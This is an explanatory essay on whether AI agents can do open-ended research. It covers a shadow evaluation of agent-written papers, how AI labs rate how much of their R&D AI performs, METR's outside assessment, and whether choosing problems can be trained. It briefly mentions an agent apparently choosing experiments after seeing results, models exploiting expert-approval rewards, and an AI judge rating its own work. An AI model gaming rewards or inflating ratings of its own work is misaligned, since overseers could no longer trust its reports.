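### Two unpublished questions

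Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on open-ended research questions. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the central question of a paper that isn't yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up their findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

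Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. That is a weaker test because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. The reviews are also unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old, for models that make predictions from tables of data. For each question, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general harness called OpenClaw. The agent had five days, later extended to six, $3,000 for model calls, extra credit for running experiments,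 and web access. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers.

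| | Paper on personas | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| References, compared with the authors' own paper | 16 against 52 | 36 against 69 |
| Share of the model budget that the agent spent | Just over a third | About 40 per cent |

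The reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgment. The reviewer of the personas paper found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agent had made some of its choices after seeing the results. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

According to the logs, the agents began with hypotheses that the researchers considered reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left.

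The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of redesigning the study, partly because the AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones and the agents treated them as about equally important.

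Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews, if they reliably distinguish good work from bad, could be used to train better researchers. Their experiment can't show whether the reviews do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

People intervened three times, to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask the agents to write more clearly. None of these interventions supplied a research idea, and a fixed program could have made the last two. The help makes the rejections more convincing, since the agents failed despite extra time and a chance to rewrite.

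### How much two rejections show

The agents had less than a week, while the authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. This difference matters less because both agents left most of their budget unused and stopped with papers that fell short of their own standard. A person in that position would probably have kept working. A fault in the harness also forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. However, the two agents' papers had much the same weaknesses, even though one run had far more restarts.

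Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, Codex, to check whether the model or the harness had caused the earlier problems. That agent found a better dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

A more serious limitation is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. A fairer test would give human researchers the same question and the same six days, and ask the same graders to grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. This would show whether an agent's paper was worse than what a good researcher could do in a week.

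Two papers are also far too few to estimate a success rate, and companies have since released stronger models. The result is best read as a description of agents in mid-2026, which could do the technical work of a research project but couldn't tell which work was worth doing.

The table sets out what each experiment adds about the five stages.

| Stage | What agents did without people | Where they fell short |
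|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Picked open problems from catalogues (Ganesan) | Neither experiment tested whether they could frame a new question |
| Planning | Proposed hypotheses like the authors' own (Kirgis and colleagues) | Dropped them after weak tests and didn't start again |
| Execution | Wrote verifiers, repaired software and ran hundreds of experiments (both) | Some agents stopped early or declined to search |
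| Interpretation | Reported ties and negative results honestly (both) | Drew a general conclusion from a few failures, and missed a reversed score |
| Judging importance | Recognised that their papers weren't good enough (Kirgis and colleagues) | Couldn't tell which flaws mattered most |

### How the laboratories measure human involvement

AI companies have much more data than outsiders on how AI systems do research, because their staff use these systems for research every day. Each company also defines human involvement in its own way.

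In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, so the claim doesn't cover choosing problems. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, so the system might have succeeded at more of these tasks unaided. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI's next goal is a model that can make progress on deep learning and alignment research by March 2028.

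Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index the same month. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

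Anthropic rated Claude at AL4 for 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) still cited these figures in mid-October.

The levels of autonomy, including AL4, describe how people and Claude divide the work, not what Claude could do alone. AL5 also includes choosing problems, so a system could complete every assigned task without help and still not reach AL5.

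Claude produced the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

A small bias in the judge could change the index considerably. If the judge recognises 90 per cent of the tasks that Claude leads, but also wrongly counts 10 per cent of the others as led by Claude, an index of 26 per cent means that Claude really leads 20 per cent. If the judge wrongly counts 20 per cent of the others, the true figure is only about 9 per cent. The February result makes this less worrying, because with either error rate the index would have been at least 10 per cent then. But the bias could have grown since, for instance if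 Claude now writes more of the records that the judge reads.

Outsiders could check this by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 400 tasks, their estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators would be well placed to rate the tasks.

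Anthropic's surveys of its staff have similar problems. In a May review of one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers. It said the report's evidence alone would not have justified the conclusion about the risks of automated research, but it agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence.

### An outside assessment in November

The most recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation inside the company. Scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was unsure of the figure.

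Staff using the company's most capable unreleased model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate, from informal polls and interviews, is much larger than the measured acceleration. People may be overestimating their gains, or the tasks that AI speeds up may not be the ones that limit overall progress.

Neither number shows that AI can do research alone, because an assistant can double the speed of research while depending on people for every important decision. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model. People remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

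According to another Anthropic figure, reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. This doesn't measure how much of their work needs help, because an agent that asks one question just before its user goes home may wait all night for the answer. But many of these agents evidently stop until someone gives them an instruction, a decision or an approval.

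Outsiders can't fully check METR's assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. METR could share its main conclusions freely. The assessment is still better evidence than the index because people who don't work for Anthropic drew the conclusions.

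### Whether choosing problems is just another skill

Some people expect AI systems to get better at choosing problems just as they get better at everything else. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how its employees' work changes with experience. Beginners fix a fault that someone else has specified, more experienced staff work out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. AI systems have already moved from fixing specified faults to working out how to reach a goal, so further training might enable them to choose problems too.

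According to gentic.news's summary of the essay, Anthropic compared people's choices of the next step in research sessions with a model's. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If the comparison was fair, models have overtaken people at an important part of research judgment. But a person had already chosen the problem in each session, and the summary still lists deciding which problems matter as a human advantage.

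thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, sees no clear bottleneck before AI can improve itself without people. It also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether poor judgment about problems was one of them.

The main difficulty with this view is that training needs something to reward. Absolute Zero rewarded a model for proposing tasks that were hard but solvable, but such a task may not be worth anyone's time. Developers could instead reward a model when experts like its questions or when other researchers later build on the answers. Expert approval is quick to collect but easy for a model to exploit, while waiting for later research could take years. Choosing problems is therefore harder to train than mathematics, but not impossible.

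A different view is that problem choice depends on human purposes, so choosing problems "without people" makes little sense. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *The Agentic Researcher*. Their framework let agents run experiments for over 20 hours without intervention, but a researcher supplied the question, the tools and any earlier work, and approved the plan. They believe that mathematical research can't be fully automated and that researchers should shape AI for their own purposes, but they decline to speculate about whether this will change.

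A stronger version of the argument is that a question is important only in relation to some aim, whereas a proof is correct whatever anyone wants. Sorting networks with 31 inputs matter to people who design certain circuits or enjoy the puzzle. If nobody had any such aim, Infinity Machine's scout could still pick a problem, but nothing would make its choice better than a random one.

This is a good objection to judging importance with no aims at all, but it doesn't show that a system can't choose its own problems. Human scientists also get many of their aims from teachers, colleagues and funders, and we still say that a scientist chose her own problem if nobody picked it for her. A model can similarly learn what people care about from its training data.

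Much of problem choice also depends little on whose aims it serves. A question whose answer would settle 50 others is a good one for almost anyone who cares about the subject. Knowing that a question is ready to be answered, or that someone answered it last year, is a skill in the ordinary sense. Training will probably supply these parts of problem choice, but the appeal to human purposes is right that the final standard of importance has to come from somewhere.

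In a test, it matters how much people narrow the choice of problem. "Improve an entry in this table" leaves a system much less to decide than "find an open problem that a program can check", which leaves less than "do something useful for coding theory". Under the removal test, picking the problem for a system counts as help, but giving every system the same broad goal isn't help with any particular choice. By that standard, Infinity Machine chose its own problem more fully in its first run than in the other two.

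Testers could measure the skill of choosing problems directly by giving several systems and several researchers the same broad goal, a week, and the same access to the literature. Each would submit five questions and briefly explain why they were worth working on. Experts who didn't know who had written each question would choose the ones they would spend a month on, and a funder would pay for work on the top choices and on a few picked at random. After two years, other experts could compare the results, using criteria the testers had set at the start. Comparing the top choices with the random picks would show whether the first experts' preferences predicted which questions led to better results. Much sooner, the testers could count how many of the questions someone had already answered.
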